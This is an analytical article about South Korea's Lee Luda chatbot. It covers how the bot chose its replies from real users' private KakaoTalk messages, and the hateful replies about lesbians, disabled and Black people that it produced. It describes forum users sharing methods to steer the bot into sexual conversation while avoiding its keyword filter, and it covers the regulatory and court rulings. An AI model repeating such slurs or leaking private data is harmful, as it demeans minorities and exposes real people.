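# The Lee Luda chatbot incident of 2021 and South Korea's debate on AI ethics

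## What was Lee Luda, and what went wrong?

Lee Luda (이루다, also written Iruda) was a South Korean chatbot with the persona of a 20-year-old female university student. Scatter Lab, a Seoul start-up, released it on Facebook Messenger on 23 December 2020 and withdrew it within three weeks, after about 750,000 people had chatted with it. By then, users had posted screenshots of its hateful replies about lesbians, disabled people and other groups. Members of online forums had shared instructions for having sexual conversations with it, and users of an older Scatter Lab app had realised that the chatbot used their private messages. In *Identifying Issue Changes of AI Chatbot ‘Iruda’ Case and Its Implications*, Choi and Hong (2021) call the incident the first case to make the Korean public aware of AI ethics as a practical problem.

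Scatter Lab had been in business since 2011 and specialized in inferring feelings from text messages. Two of its apps, Text At and Science of Love, analyzed conversations from KakaoTalk, South Korea's dominant messaging app. Kakao, which owns KakaoTalk, had no part in making Lee Luda. Users exported a chat with a partner or a crush, uploaded the file and paid a fee for a report on how much affection the other person's messages showed. Scatter Lab had raised more than 6.4 billion won, some of it from the games company NCSOFT and from SoftBank Ventures, according to Oh's *Navigating Gendered Anthropomorphism in AI Ethics* (2025). The apps also gave the company an enormous collection of young Koreans' private conversations, a kind of data that developers of small-talk chatbots are usually short of.

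Scatter Lab presented its chatbot as a 20-year-old woman. Oh describes the character's Instagram pictures, which showed a slender young woman with big eyes in crop tops and baggy jeans, and her stated ambition to be everyone's first AI friend. When asked why the character was a 20-year-old woman, Scatter Lab's chief executive, Kim Jong-yoon, said the company was also considering a male version and the female one had simply come out first, according to The Korea Herald's *CEO says controversial AI chatbot ‘Luda’ will socialize in time* (2021).

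### How the chatbot produced a reply

The 2020 version of Lee Luda chose each reply from a database of sentences that real people had typed to one another, whereas ChatGPT and similar systems compose an answer word by word. Scatter Lab therefore used the KakaoTalk messages both to train the model that chose the replies and to fill the database.

In April 2021, South Korea's privacy regulator, the Personal Information Protection Commission (PIPC), found that Scatter Lab had trained the chatbot on about 9.4 billion sentences from some 600,000 users of the two apps (Jo, *AI Chatbot 'Iruda' Developer Fined 103.3 Million Won for 'KakaoTalk Conversation Theft'*). It also found that the database from which the chatbot drew its replies held about 100 million sentences by women in their twenties. Scatter Lab had always given the total as 10 billion messages, which looks like the 9.4 billion rounded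 up. The Korea Times (2021) printed "some 100 billion", probably a translation error, because Korean counts large numbers in units of 100 million and 10 billion is written "100억". The regulator's figure of 9.4 billion is preferable because it rests on an investigation.

The fullest public description of the software is *이루다 Overview* (Yoon, 2023), a set of slides from Hanyang University. The model was related to BERT, a language model Google published in 2018 that processes text but does not generate it. Scatter Lab's developers trained their model only on dialogue. By 2020 they had 400 gigabytes of it and a model with about 400 million parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. They trained the model on two tasks, predicting hidden words in a message and identifying whether pieces of text were in their original order. They then tuned it on examples labelled for how good a reply was.

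When a user typed something, the program took up to the last ten turns of the conversation and converted them into a list of numbers representing their meaning. It then fetched the sentences in the response database whose numbers were closest, which cut 100 million candidates to a manageable few. The model scored each of these on how well it would work as the next line, and the program sent the one with the highest score. Yoon illustrates the scoring with a 2019 version of the model. As replies to a question about what to eat tonight, "how about black-bean noodles?" scores 0.9, "whoa, me too!" scores 0.6, and a noncommittal "hmm…" scores 0.01.

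Lee Luda sounded like a young woman because young women had written the lines in the database and the developers had removed those that did not suit the persona. The model that selected the lines received only the conversation as input. The developers did not add a profile of the character to the input until Luda 2.0 in 2022.

In an invented example, a 24-year-old in Seoul writes to her boyfriend: "Haneul, come over, top floor of the building behind Mangwon Market." Some weeks later, wondering how much he likes her, she exports their conversation, including his messages, and uploads it to Science of Love. She reads her report and forgets about it, but Scatter Lab keeps the file.

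In 2020 Haneul's message went into the training data. The PIPC found that the company took no steps at this stage to delete or encrypt the names, phone numbers and addresses in the conversations. During training, the model predicted hidden words in a sentence, adjusted its parameters slightly and repeated this for several billion sentences. This model could only score sentences, so training alone could not have shown anyone her name.

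The copy of her sentence in the response database could reach a stranger. The sentence qualifies for the database because its writer is a woman in her twenties, and it is stored without the conversation around it. By its own account, Scatter Lab filtered the database by removing digits and Latin letters and using an algorithm to look for names. Her sentence has no digits. It does contain the common given name Haneul, but that is also the Korean word for "sky", and a program looking at one short sentence may well mistake the name for the word. Yonhap's *Chatbot Luda controversy leave questions over AI ethics, data collection* (2021) reported the company's admission that January that its filter had missed some real names depending on the context. When a stranger types "Where do you live?", the model gives the top score to her sentence about a place behind Mangwon Market because it fits the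 question well, and the stranger receives a first name and directions to a real home.

Moon (2021), in *Lee Lu-da outed as AI Frankenstein's monster*, reports a similar case in which a user asked for the character's home address and got someone else's. Bank details are harder to explain. A filter that removes every digit will block an account number written in figures, but not the name of a bank or account holder, or a number spelled out in Korean syllables.

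Offensive replies could arise the same way. If a woman had once written to a friend that she found lesbians disgusting, the program could retrieve that sentence when a user raised the subject. The database held single sentences, so "I really hate that, it's creepy" might also have begun as a remark about a cockroach and become a slur only when the program used it to answer a question about lesbians. It is impossible to tell from a screenshot which of the two happened. In both cases the model was scoring how well a line fitted the conversation, and a list of banned words would catch neither sentence because neither contains an obviously forbidden word.

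### From the release to the withdrawal

Scatter Lab tested the chatbot for about six months before releasing it. Choi and Hong date the start of the test to 15 June 2020 and count 1,500 testers. In an interview with Chae (2021) in *Lee Lu-da 2.0*, Kim Jong-yoon later put the number at about 2,000 and said the company had picked biased and violent keywords out of the testers' conversations and barred the chatbot from using them.

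The press hardly noticed the launch on 23 December. Choi and Hong searched the news pages of the portal Naver and found six articles from the start of the test to 7 January, and 340 from the next five days. The chatbot still had more than 320,000 users in early January, about 210,000 of them on any given day, and 85% were in their teens, according to Choi's *Sexual Harassment, Homophobia, and KakaoTalk Chat Collection?*. The final total was 750,000 in most reports, about 800,000 in Choi and Hong's study and 820,000 in the chief executive's account that August.

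The first sign of trouble came on 30 December, a week after the release, when someone sexualised the character in a post on Arca.live, an online forum with a mostly male membership. More posts followed on other boards, including one titled "How to make Luda a sex slave", with screenshots as proof. The program picked its replies from a database of sentences from couples' private chats, choosing whichever best fitted the preceding turns. Scatter Lab had blocked certain keywords, but a user who avoided them could still lead the conversation to a point where a sexual sentence fitted best.

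Kim Jong-yoon replied to the criticism on the company's blog on Friday, 8 January. Kim wrote that the company had expected users to harass the chatbot, that no keyword filter could stop every inappropriate conversation, and that the developers would use the hostile messages as training material, with first results by the end of March. Many people had compared the case with Tay, a 2016 Microsoft chatbot that learned from Twitter users and was posting racist messages within hours. Kim rejected the comparison because Lee Luda did not learn immediately from what users typed. But if users' messages did not flow into the database, the hateful sentences must already have been there on the day of release.

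Screenshots of such sentences spread over the same days. Asked about lesbians, the chatbot replied "I really hate them" and called them "disgusting", in The Korea Herald's translation. Bu reports in *Hate Speech and Personal Information Leak Allegations... AI 'Iruda' Controversy Continues* that it also used the word "disgusting" about subway seats reserved for pregnant women, and said that Black people "look creepy". A reply about disability has been translated into English in two ways. In Bu's version, the user asks what happens if someone is disabled, and the chatbot answers that "they have no choice but to die". In Moon's, the user asks what the character would do if disabled, and it answers, "I'd rather die." These are probably the same exchange, since Korean often leaves out the subject of a sentence and the translators seem to have filled it in differently. The first version condemns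 other people and the second is a remark about oneself, though few disabled readers would have found the second much less hurtful.

By 10 January, users of Science of Love were protesting that their own conversations had leaked. Scatter Lab had advertised the origin of its data to the industry, but the app's users had been given only a line in the privacy policy about "new service development". Choi reports their complaint that real names, bank account numbers and account holders' names had appeared unaltered in the chatbot's replies. Oh adds addresses, down to the building and flat. Some users told the chatbot an ex-lover's pet name and felt that it answered in that person's manner. This is weak evidence of a leak, because a pet name would steer the program towards couples' messages in general, whoever had written them.

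It is disputed how many of the other screenshots were real. Kim Jong-yoon told Chae that 19 of about 20 controversial screenshots were either manipulated or "mosaics". But the company had conceded in January that names had slipped past its filter, so it is well established that real names could appear. The claim that account numbers appeared rests on users' reports, which the company has contested.

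On Monday, 11 January, Scatter Lab apologised for the discriminatory replies and announced that it would suspend the service. Sources differ on whether the suspension dates from the 11th or the 12th because, according to Choi and Hong, the company announced it on the first day and shut the service down on the second. In its statement, the company still maintained that no identifying information had leaked. On the 12th, a user of Science of Love responded with a petition to the presidential office, calling for the service to be closed and the data destroyed. According to Bu's summary in *Irooda Personal Information Leak... Data Must Be Disposed*, the petitioner objected in particular that the company had used couples' intimate conversations to build a character that it knew people would sexually harass. Other users were organising a lawsuit, and the PIPC opened an inquiry.

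Scatter Lab apologized again at about 11 p.m. on 13 January, this time for its handling of personal data. Cho, in *Apology from 'Iruda' Developer After 5 Days of Controversy*, calls this the first official apology, but the company had already issued one on Monday. Scatter Lab now also admitted that it had published some of its development work on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. The files included a test sample of real KakaoTalk conversations from which the automatic filter had not removed all personal details. The company said the sample contained 100 conversations and about 1,700 sentences; the PIPC later counted 1,431 sentences, with 22 given names and 34 place names in them. Scatter Lab hid the files from public view. It offered to delete data only for people who asked, and still maintained that the way it had collected the conversations raised no legal issue.

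Two days later, on Friday, 15 January, the company went further and promised to destroy Lee Luda's entire database and the dialogue model as soon as the investigations ended, according to Koo, in *AI Chatbot 'Iruda' DB and Deep Learning Model to Be Discarded*. It presented this as a concession to users' worries and denied any danger, saying that the database consisted of separate sentences with the identifying details removed and that the model stored only numerical values. This is a fair point about the model, which could not write its own replies, but it is much less convincing about the database, since a single sentence can contain a name and an address.

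The promise also did not cover the original conversations that people had uploaded to Text At and Science of Love. The company would delete those and leave them out of future models only at a user's request, so the woman in the example would have had to know that her message was there and ask for its removal. In August 2021, when it was already working on a successor, Scatter Lab told Chae that it had erased all the databases and conversations it had collected in developing Lee Luda.

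## Who was to blame for the hateful replies and the sexual abuse?

Koreans were arguing over who was responsible before the service closed. Lee Jae-woong, who founded the web portal Daum and later ran the car-sharing company Socar, blamed Scatter Lab. Namgung Hoon, the chief executive of Kakao Games, blamed the society whose conversations the program repeated. Other people blamed the users, or the decision to make the character a young woman. Part of the disagreement comes from treating the hateful replies and the sexual abuse as one problem. The hateful sentences were in the response database on the day of release, whereas sexual conversations usually happened because users set out to have them.

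### What users did, and the company's first defence

People abused the character together. In *'Female College Student AI' Iruda Faces Homophobia Controversy*, Choi describes forum members calling it a "slut", asking one another for instructions and wanting to know how far it would go. They seem to have been addressing one another as much as the program.

It is hard to say how common this abuse was. Cho, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Assessing How Users Display Self-Disclosure and Authenticity in Conversation with Human-Like Agents*, used 639 screenshots that users had posted on the Lee Luda board of DC Inside, a large Korean forum site, while the service was running. Three native Korean speakers labelled each one by the kind of conversation and by what the user seemed to want. Choi, Jeong and colleagues (2025) kept 609 of the dialogues for *RICoTA*, a dataset for testing chatbot safety.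 The labellers had classed 51 of these as hate speech or sexual harassment, 300 as casual chat with no particular purpose, 109 as technical tests, 70 as questions about social issues, 59 as attempts to "tame" the character or play a dating game, and 20 as attempts to extract private information.

Taming and harassment together make up 18% of the total. That percentage is not a reliable estimate for all 750,000 users, because the board was a kind of fan club, people post what they think is worth showing, and the labellers agreed only moderately. The figures are still evidence against the idea that the typical enthusiast was an abuser, but they don't cover Arca.live, the forum where the controversy started.

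In the blog post of 8 January, Kim Jong-yoon defended the company by calling users' abuse of the chatbot "fully expected". The Korea Herald reported that Kim thought it made little difference whether the user was a man or a woman, or which sex the company had given the AI. The company planned to train the program on hostile messages, with human labellers marking which replies were acceptable.

Scatter Lab's admission that it had foreseen the abuse was candid, but probably made the company's position worse. When Microsoft apologised for its chatbot Tay in 2016, its vice-president Peter Lee took responsibility for failing to foresee such misuse, as Oh recalls. Scatter Lab had foreseen it and still released its chatbot, with a keyword filter that Kim knew was inadequate.

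### Did the users teach it to hate?

Some reports blamed users for the hateful replies as well. The Diplomat's *Chatbot Gone Awry Starts Conversations About AI Ethics in South Korea* (2021) said users trained the chatbot to produce hate speech against women, sexual minorities, foreigners and disabled people. That description fits Tay better than Lee Luda. Lee Luda's users could steer their own chats, but by Kim's account they were not changing what it told everyone else.

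Oh also doubts that users taught the chatbot its prejudices, since the hateful replies appeared within days. But Oh finds it hard to believe that couples' messages were full of hatred of homosexuality, and concludes that it is difficult to blame either the developers or the users without seeing the data. The replies could have come from the messages even if such hatred was rare in them. If one sentence in a million was hateful, a database of 100 million sentences held a hundred hateful ones, and the program was designed to select the sentence that best fitted the conversation.

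The wording of the question mattered too. On 9 January Lee Jae-woong posted a screenshot in which a user asks the character why it is sensitive about lesbians and why it dislikes them. The second question presumes dislike, and a program that selects the most likely next line will tend to express some. The first question suggests that the character had already reacted badly, in which case it was natural to ask why, though a defender of the company could call the wording a trap. A chatbot released to the public has to be able to handle such questions.

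### The case against the company

Lee Jae-woong thought Scatter Lab was a bigger problem than the abusive users, because it had offered a service "below the level of social consensus". In his view, if the training data was biased, the company should have corrected or supplemented it, and could not blame the data or the software. Lee wanted Scatter Lab to suspend the chatbot, have it checked for discrimination and hatred, and then bring it back.

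The Korea Artificial Intelligence Ethics Association took a similar position on 11 January. It asked for the service to be suspended and re-released only after improvement, as Lim reports in *'Iruda' Engulfed in Discrimination and Hate Controversy*. The association's chairman, Jeon Chang-bae, held the firm fundamentally responsible for launching an ill-prepared service, according to Lee (2021) in *Controversial chatbot leaves lessons on AI use ethics*. Jeon argued that deep learning can give unpredictable results, so the developers should have run enough simulations and trials first. Jeon proposed education in schools to address the users' behaviour, partly because some of today's pupils will become developers.

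Scatter Lab had run a trial, but Kim told Chae that forbidden words drawn from 2,000 testers were not enough for 820,000 users. That explains the incomplete list, but not why the company relied on a list at all or went from 2,000 people to the general public in one step. In 2017, Wolf, Miller and Grodzinsky, whom Oh cites, wrote about Tay and argued that developers of learning software owe the public extra care and should limit the software's contact with people until they have tested it thoroughly. If Scatter Lab had admitted 20,000 people and then 100,000, it would probably have found the same replies, and far fewer people would have read them.

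It is harder for the critics to say whose standard the chatbot had failed to meet. Lee Jae-woong appealed to a social consensus and to an anti-discrimination act that Jang Hye-young, a lawmaker of the small Justice Party, had proposed. But parliament had not passed the act, and Oh links the absence of a comprehensive law to a lack of agreement in South Korea about discrimination. Kim said in August 2021 that "I don't like that person" is harmless in one conversation and discriminatory in another, and that even scholars have no clear answer, so the company now had three people judge each piece of data. This is a fair point about borderline sentences, but calling lesbians disgusting is not borderline, and Scatter Lab did not defend it as such. In its apology, quoted by Chae (2021) in *Scatter Lab investigated, but not for odd messages*, the company said that the comments "do not reflect the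 company's stance".

Some civic groups also blamed the government. On 13 January a coalition including Lawyers for a Democratic Society and People's Solidarity for Participatory Democracy denounced it for promoting the AI industry at the expense of digital rights, according to The Diplomat. On 3 February these two and other civic groups petitioned the National Human Rights Commission over the chatbot's language about women and minorities. According to Daum News' *Civic groups file petition over human rights violations by chatbot Luda*, the groups complained that Korean businesses were adopting new technologies without question while no law or public body protected citizens' rights. A gap in the law may explain why nobody stopped Scatter Lab beforehand, but it does not excuse the company's decisions.

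It is less clear how the wider public divided the blame. Social media users ran a hashtag campaign, "Stop_Iruda_Operation", which Choi reported on 10 January, but people could have joined it for several reasons. Choi and Hong ran a topic model, a program that groups words that often occur together, on 963 news articles about the affair. They obtained 16 topics across three periods: five for the launch, four for the controversy and seven for the suspension. These topics reflect what journalists wrote about, which is at best a rough guide to whom their readers blamed.

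### Was it only a mirror?

Namgung Hoon gave the best-known defence of the chatbot on Facebook on 11 January. Namgung wrote that the character had "merely exposed" hatred that already existed in the generation whose conversations it had learned from, and that if anyone ought to reflect, it was society. Bu also reports, in *Kakao Games' Namgung Hoon on AI 'Iruda' Controversy*, that Namgung thought such answers would be unacceptable from an AI teacher or counsellor. In Namgung's view, however, this was just one of countless AI characters to come, and unsuitable regulation might stifle a new industry.

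There is something in this. Somebody had typed those sentences, and removing them from a database changes nobody's opinion of lesbians.

The mirror argument is a weak excuse for Scatter Lab, because the company had selected what the chatbot would reflect. Lee Jae-woong had written a day earlier, in a post quoted by Bu, that an AI is no more neutral than the people who design it, choose its data and train it, so people have to check its output. According to Scatter Lab's later ethics checklist, which Oh analyses, the company removed lines that did not fit the persona, including talk of military service and professional work. The developers had therefore searched the material for remarks that were out of character, but remarks about lesbians and disabled people had stayed in.

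Scatter Lab could fairly argue that hateful sentences are harder to find than talk of the army, because they may contain no telltale word. But the company could still have kept the program from giving opinions on groups of people. That rule would have been crude, and a lesbian user might reasonably have resented a companion that changed the subject whenever she mentioned her sexuality, but it would have been better than the program telling her she was disgusting.

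The comparison with a mirror also leaves out the audience. The program could take a contemptuous sentence that a woman had written only to her boyfriend and send it to any of several hundred thousand people, most of them teenagers and some of them members of the group it insulted. Namgung's distinction between a counsellor and an ordinary character does not help much here, because Scatter Lab had introduced this character as a friend, and contempt from a friend can hurt at least as much as contempt from a teacher.

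### Why a woman of twenty?

Lee Jae-woong also objected to the persona. Lee wrote that women of that age easily become targets of sexual harassment in South Korea, and that developers who had kept this in mind would have chosen a different age and gender.

Kim had first said only that the female version happened to be ready sooner. In a broadcast interview that Oh quotes, Choi Ye-ji, who was in charge of the product, added that most of the development team were women and thought they would be better at creating a female character, and that the main target audience was teenage girls and women in their twenties and thirties. In August Kim told Chae that these developers cared a great deal about women's rights, and rejected the claim that the company had made the character for sexual harassment. Oh answers that the chief executive, the co-founders and most of the engineers were men. The make-up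 of the staff does little to settle who was to blame, because even a well-meaning team can design a character that attracts abuse, and this company expected the abuse.

Kim's claim that people would have harassed a male chatbot just as much is a better reply, but Kim supported it only with the company's experience, and the forum members used insults meant for women. A drawback of Lee's remedy is that if companies avoid young female characters because some men will abuse them, those men end up deciding which characters everyone else can talk to, including the girls and women for whom Scatter Lab said it had designed Lee Luda.

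How the character responded to abuse may have mattered more than its age or sex. Oh points out that the data recorded femininity as young women perform it for the men they are dating. The program could give a stranger who had just insulted the character the same warm reply a woman gives to her boyfriend's advances. The character could therefore be compliant without anyone at Scatter Lab designing it that way. A male character built from boyfriends' messages would probably have been compliant too, which suggests that using couples' conversations did at least as much damage as the choice of gender.

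Other companies had already faced this problem. Apple's assistant Siri used to answer an obscene insult with "I'd blush if I could", and a 2019 UNESCO report that Oh cites took the phrase as its title and criticised such meek replies. A Brazilian bank took the opposite approach and advertised a female assistant that talked back to harassers. This met a widespread backlash on social media, which Beatrys and Peruzzo (2025) analyse in *Real Harassment, Virtual Robots?*.

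In *데이터화 사회에 여성은 존재하는가?* ("Are Women Visible in Data Societies?"), Lee Hee-eun (2021), a communication scholar at Chosun University, doubts that a better algorithm and properly collected data would solve the problem. Lee asks whether the real mistake was trying to build a "friend-like woman" who could chat as naturally as a human being. Lee's alternative is an assistant with a limited purpose, such as SARA, which helped visitors at the Davos forum and had learned from conversations held under controlled conditions for that purpose. The best reply comes from the users who wrote to Scatter Lab after the closure. One said that the chatbot had wished them a happy birthday when even their parents had not. A conference assistant could not have replaced that, but a company that becomes so important to lonely people also has more responsibility for what its product tells them.

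The chatbot's human likeness also affected the argument about blame. In the statement announcing the suspension, Kim compared the chatbot to an immature child who had just begun talking to people. Oh objects that this spreads responsibility over everyone who spoke to it. *인공지능 기술 신화로서 의인화 비판* (2023) ("Questioning Anthropomorphism as an AI Techno-myth") argues that people humanised the program as a persona, a sexual object and a child, and that together these hid the developers, users and regulators who had made the chatbot what it was. It does not attribute this to a deliberate strategy by the company. Even if one accepts the comparison with a child, it is a poor defence, because people expect parents to apologise when their small child insults a stranger.

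### Can anyone sexually harass a chatbot?

Members of Arca.live argued about this, according to a 2022 article by Sohn that Oh cites. Some said an algorithm is not alive, so human laws cannot apply to it. Others thought anything with a degree of intelligence should have the same dignity and rights as a person. The first group was surely right about this program. It converted text into numbers and ranked stored sentences, and there is no good reason to think it could feel humiliated.

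The people who sold the chatbot and the people who used it may still have done something wrong, because the moral standards at issue apply to them rather than to the AI. In May 2021, Cha's *Controversy Over Hate and Racist Remarks* found that some people were uncomfortable with applying moral standards to AI at all.

The users may have harmed themselves by practising a contempt that they might carry over to real women. People have long made a similar argument about cruelty to animals. But millions of people kill characters in video games and remain gentle, and some of those who provoked Lee Luda were no doubt just curious about what it would do. The worry is more convincing for someone who spent weeks "taming" a chatbot designed to sound like a real student. Even then, it is a guess about the user's character that counting screenshots cannot test.

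The argument that the abuse harmed women in general rests on events in South Korea at the time. The Diplomat connects the abuse with the #MeToo movement and with the "Nth Room" case, in which a ring on the messaging app Telegram blackmailed women and girls and circulated sexual images of them. Oh adds Sora.net, a website notorious for images posted without women's consent, and notes that the courts jailed the main perpetrators in these cases while most of the people who exchanged the material went unpunished. Those crimes were far worse than anything done to a chatbot because they had real victims. The abuse of Lee Luda resembled them in that men traded instructions and proof with one another, on forums that women could read. Neither Oh nor The Diplomat measures whether it led to any abuse of women, so the harm they can point to is the insult itself and the encouragement that forum members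 gave each other.

The women whose messages Scatter Lab reused have the most direct complaint. Suppose that the woman who invited Haneul to the building behind Mangwon Market had also written him something intimate. A stranger leads the chatbot towards sex, the program sends him her sentence, and he posts it on a forum to amuse his friends. *Regulating Artificial Intelligence Intimacies* (Parke, 2025) treats Lee Luda as a case of simulated intimacy made from the intimate data of real users, which is almost literally true in this example. She could object even if, as Scatter Lab could reply, the sentence does not identify her and she will never know. People object to a hidden camera in a changing room even when nobody can recognise them in the pictures. The Science of Love user who petitioned the presidential office on 12 January objected on similar grounds, and that objection would stand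 even if the chatbot had never revealed a name.

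## Was it lawful to build the chatbot from private messages?

On 28 April 2021, about 100 days after opening its inquiry, the PIPC ruled that building the chatbot from private messages was unlawful. The regulator found eight violations of the Personal Information Protection Act (PIPA). It ordered Scatter Lab to pay 103.3 million won, about $92,900, and to correct its practices. This was the first time the South Korean government had penalised an AI company for indiscriminate use of personal data. In June 2025 a civil court agreed on the main points and awarded compensation to users who had sued, but Scatter Lab has appealed.

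PIPA lets a company use people's data for research without their consent if it first disguises their identities, and Scatter Lab argued that it had met these conditions. The PIPC consulted companies, lawyers, academics and civic groups before deciding. "Even the experts did not agree," PIPC chairman Yoon Jong-in said afterwards, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *South Korea* (2021).

### Why logging in did not count as consent

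The privacy policies of Text At and Science of Love listed "new service development" as a purpose of data collection. Park (2021) explains in *Case Study of the AI Chatting Service's Violation of the PIPA* that Scatter Lab treated logging in as agreement to this. The PIPC held that users had not agreed to a service like Lee Luda by logging in, and that nobody could have foreseen such a use from that phrase. According to Park, the regulator stressed that the new service could reveal a user's conversations to other people. Jo reports that it also found that the clause restricted people's control over their own information and exposed them to harm they could not predict.

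South Korea, like many other countries, does not let a company that collects personal data for one purpose use it for another without a new legal basis. According to Jeon, Go and Namgung (2022), Lee Luda was the first South Korean case to raise the question of whether training an AI falls outside the original purpose of collection.

The woman who wrote to Haneul about the building behind Mangwon Market had uploaded their chat for a report on how much he liked her. She could hardly have been surprised if Scatter Lab had used the file to make such reports more accurate. An app that suggested birthday presents for him would have been a borderline case. But she could not have guessed that a character on Facebook would send her sentence to strangers. The phrase "new service development" covers both the birthday app and the chatbot, so she could learn almost nothing from it about what she was accepting.

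Park explains that companies write such vague clauses because they often think of a new use for data only after collecting it, when it is hard to go back to everyone for permission. It is hard to reach people who have stopped using an app, but Scatter Lab could have asked everyone still using Science of Love in 2020 through the app itself. Many would probably have refused, which was a reason to ask them.

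### The person at the other end

Even a perfect consent clause would have covered only one person in each conversation. Haneul never opened Science of Love and may not know that it exists, yet the company received his messages along with hers. His name also appears in the sentence she wrote, so the chatbot would expose him by repeating it.

PIPA protects the person the information is about, no matter who hands it over. Haneul therefore had the same interest in his messages as any user had in theirs, and his girlfriend could not consent for him. But the PIPC counted the people affected as 600,000 users and asked whether those users had agreed. None of the eight violations deals separately with partners and friends who had never used the apps. The users' partners and friends could number in the hundreds of thousands, although some would have been users themselves.

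People have long shown a partner's messages to a friend and asked what they mean, and Science of Love sold a computerised version of that advice, so it would be harsh to call every upload a violation of the partner's privacy. But a friend who gives advice does not usually keep a copy of the conversation and read lines from it to strangers. Once the scandal broke, Haneul was also in a worse position than his girlfriend, because Scatter Lab offered to delete conversations for people who asked, and he had no reason to ask.

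### Training, replies and the files on GitHub

The PIPC examined what the company had done with the messages at each stage. The company had trained the model on messages that still contained personal details. It argued that the finished model stored only numerical values, which was relevant to the risk of a leak but did not make the training lawful. PIPA's definition of "processing", which the Supreme Court of Korea quotes in case *2024다210554* (2025), includes storing, editing, searching and using personal data. Training a model on private messages is a use of them, even if nobody can extract them afterwards.

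The response database was a more obvious problem, since the program sent its sentences to the public word for word. The PIPC covered both the training and the database in a single finding that the company had used the messages for Lee Luda's "learning and operation" beyond the purpose for which it had collected them. It is therefore unclear how severely the regulator would have treated a company that trained a model on the messages but never repeated them. Its argument about revealing conversations to other people applies fully to the database but hardly at all to the model, while its argument that users could not have foreseen the use applies to both. The experts probably disagreed most about training.

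Scatter Lab had also published messages in the sample of 1,431 sentences on GitHub, which was online from October 2019 to January 2021. Besides given names and place names, the files showed the speakers' sex and whether they were friends or lovers. The Future of Privacy Forum reports that the place names excluded districts and neighbourhoods, whereas Jo and Park both report that they were names of districts and neighbourhoods. The English version looks like a mistranslation. The difference matters because a man called Haneul with a girlfriend in Mangwon is much easier to find than one with a girlfriend somewhere in Seoul.

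The PIPC applied Article 28-2(2) of PIPA to these files. That rule requires anyone who gives pseudonymised information to a third party to leave out anything that could help identify a particular person. The regulator thus treated the GitHub sample as poorly pseudonymised, since removing the surnames still left too much information that could help identify people.

### Could Scatter Lab call it research?

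The company's best defence was that it did not need consent at all. A February 2020 amendment to PIPA had introduced the category of pseudonymised information, which is data that cannot identify a person without additional information. Article 28-2(1) allows companies to process such information without consent for statistics, scientific research and archiving in the public interest. This exception would have covered both Haneul's messages and his girlfriend's, which no consent clause could do.

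The company's commercial aims did not rule out the research defence. In a bulletin of 13 May 2021, the law firm Shin & Kim advised clients that PIPA permits pseudonymisation to develop new services. That purpose was too vague to establish consent, but it might therefore have been acceptable as research if Scatter Lab had first pseudonymised the messages properly.

Training a language model looks a good deal like research, but the company had trained its model without disguising the messages. It had filtered the response database, though imperfectly, but that database served a product for the general public, which is hard to call research.

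Shin & Kim expected the decision to create considerable regulatory risk for other companies that use "unstructured data", such as text, speech and video, and thought it was probably only the beginning of regulation. Park, a partner at the firm, explains that a company can delete the "name" column from a table of customers, but personal details can appear anywhere in a chat and in any form, so finding them all is practically impossible. Park suggests that the authorities should punish a company for missing some of them only if it acted deliberately or with gross negligence, but concedes that even then a company would find it hard to know how thorough it had to be.

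Park considered a regulatory sandbox, in which the government temporarily suspends certain rules for a new product. The government had already used one to let public agencies send electronic notices without asking each recipient for consent to convert their resident registration number into another identifier. But Park concluded that sandboxes are better suited to rules that restrict business than to rules that protect individual rights, and that parliament should decide which uses of data are fair.

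This is a reasonable worry for a company that has tried hard to remove personal information and missed a nickname, but it does little to excuse Scatter Lab's handling of its training data. A program can find nearly every Korean mobile number by looking for the usual pattern of digits, and Scatter Lab knew how to remove digits because it had done so in its response database. Shin & Kim advises the kind of companies that would benefit from a more lenient rule, though its lawyers may still be right about the technical problem.

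According to both the bulletin and Park's article, Scatter Lab also broke the rules by sharing the sentences in the response database without pseudonymising them. Jo's account of the decision includes no separate finding of this kind and links the pseudonymisation rule only to GitHub. The PIPC seems to have treated the database as a use of data beyond the original purpose.

### The eight violations and the penalty

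Jo reports the violations service by service. In Text At and Science of Love, Scatter Lab had:

1. failed to inform people clearly and obtain their consent;
2. collected the data of children under 14 without the consent of a parent or guardian;
3. processed information about people's sex lives without separate consent;
4. kept the data of people who had closed their accounts;
5. failed to destroy, or store separately, the data of people who had not used the service for more than a year.

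In Lee Luda, it had:

6. collected the data of children under 14 without the consent of a parent or guardian;
7. used KakaoTalk messages for training and operation beyond the purpose of collection.

On GitHub, it had:

8. published pseudonymised information with details that could help to identify people.

The first five would have been unlawful even if Scatter Lab had never built a chatbot. They also made the chatbot's effects worse. If the woman in the example had not used the app for more than a year, the company should already have destroyed her file or moved it to separate storage. Someone who had closed an account after a break-up had even more reason to think the messages were gone.

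Yonhap's *Developer of AI chatbot service fined for massive personal data breach* (2021) reports that 48,000 children under 14 used Text At, 120,000 used Science of Love and 39,000 used Lee Luda. The total is 207,000, although a child who used two of the services may be counted twice. Scatter Lab had set no age limit for its apps. After the decision, it promised to restrict its services for children under 14.

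The penalty consisted of a surcharge of 55.5 million won and administrative fines of 47.8 million won. The total was about 172 won, or roughly 15 US cents, for each of the 600,000 users, and none of it went to them. It was less than 2% of the 6.4 billion won that the company had raised from investors. This is a very low price for 9.4 billion private sentences, and a company concerned only with money might have considered it worth paying. Scatter Lab probably lost far more by withdrawing its product and promising to destroy the model and the database.

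### The civil suit

People who wanted compensation had to go to court themselves. By the evening of 21 January 2021, 286 had applied through an online platform for joint lawsuits, and about 300 were to take part in the first round, according to Kang's *AI Chatbot 'Iruda' Personal Information Leak Class Action Lawsuit Officially Begins*.

The plaintiffs first asked the court to preserve the response database, which Scatter Lab had just promised to destroy, and the original conversations. Without the database, they might have been unable to prove that the company had used their messages. Their lawyers, from the firm Taerim, planned to secure the evidence and then claim damages once the government had finished investigating.

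According to Hogan Lovells' *Class Action Plaintiffs v. Scatter Lab*, the Seoul Eastern District Court ruled on 12 June 2025 that Scatter Lab had failed to obtain clear and meaningful consent. The court also rejected the company's arguments that it had pseudonymised the data sufficiently and that training the chatbot was scientific research exempt from the need for consent. It agreed with the PIPC on consent, but on research it went further than the regulator's published findings, which were based on the purpose of collection. The court's figures for users and messages match the PIPC's, so the official investigation probably spared the plaintiffs much of the work of proving what had happened.

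*South Korean AI developer appeals court-ordered payouts in data-breach lawsuit* (Lee, 2025) reports awards of 100,000 to 400,000 won per person, about $73 to $290. The court may have given more to people whose sensitive information was involved, since PIPA requires separate consent for information about a person's sex life. This is a guess based on the range, as Hogan Lovells does not explain how the court set each amount.

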